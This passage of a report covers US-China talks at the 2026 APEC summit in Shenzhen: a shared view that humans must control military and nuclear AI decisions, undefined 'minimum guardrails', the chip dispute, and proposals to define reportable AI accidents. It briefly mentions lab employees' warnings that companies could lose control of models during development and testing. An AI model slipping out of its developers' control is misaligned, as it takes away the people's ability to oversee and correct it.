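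They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). This extends an agreement Xi and President Biden made at the 2024 APEC summit in Lima that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement addresses lab employees' warnings about companies losing control of models during development and testing.

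BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader understanding, but no rules for these guardrails have been published. Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The dispute over chips continued, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought new American restrictions would test the truce.

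Kanchwala notes that the AI channel's status was unclear by December. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. Gong wants the two governments to agree first on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. If the governments adopted definitions as narrow as California's, they might not have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face.
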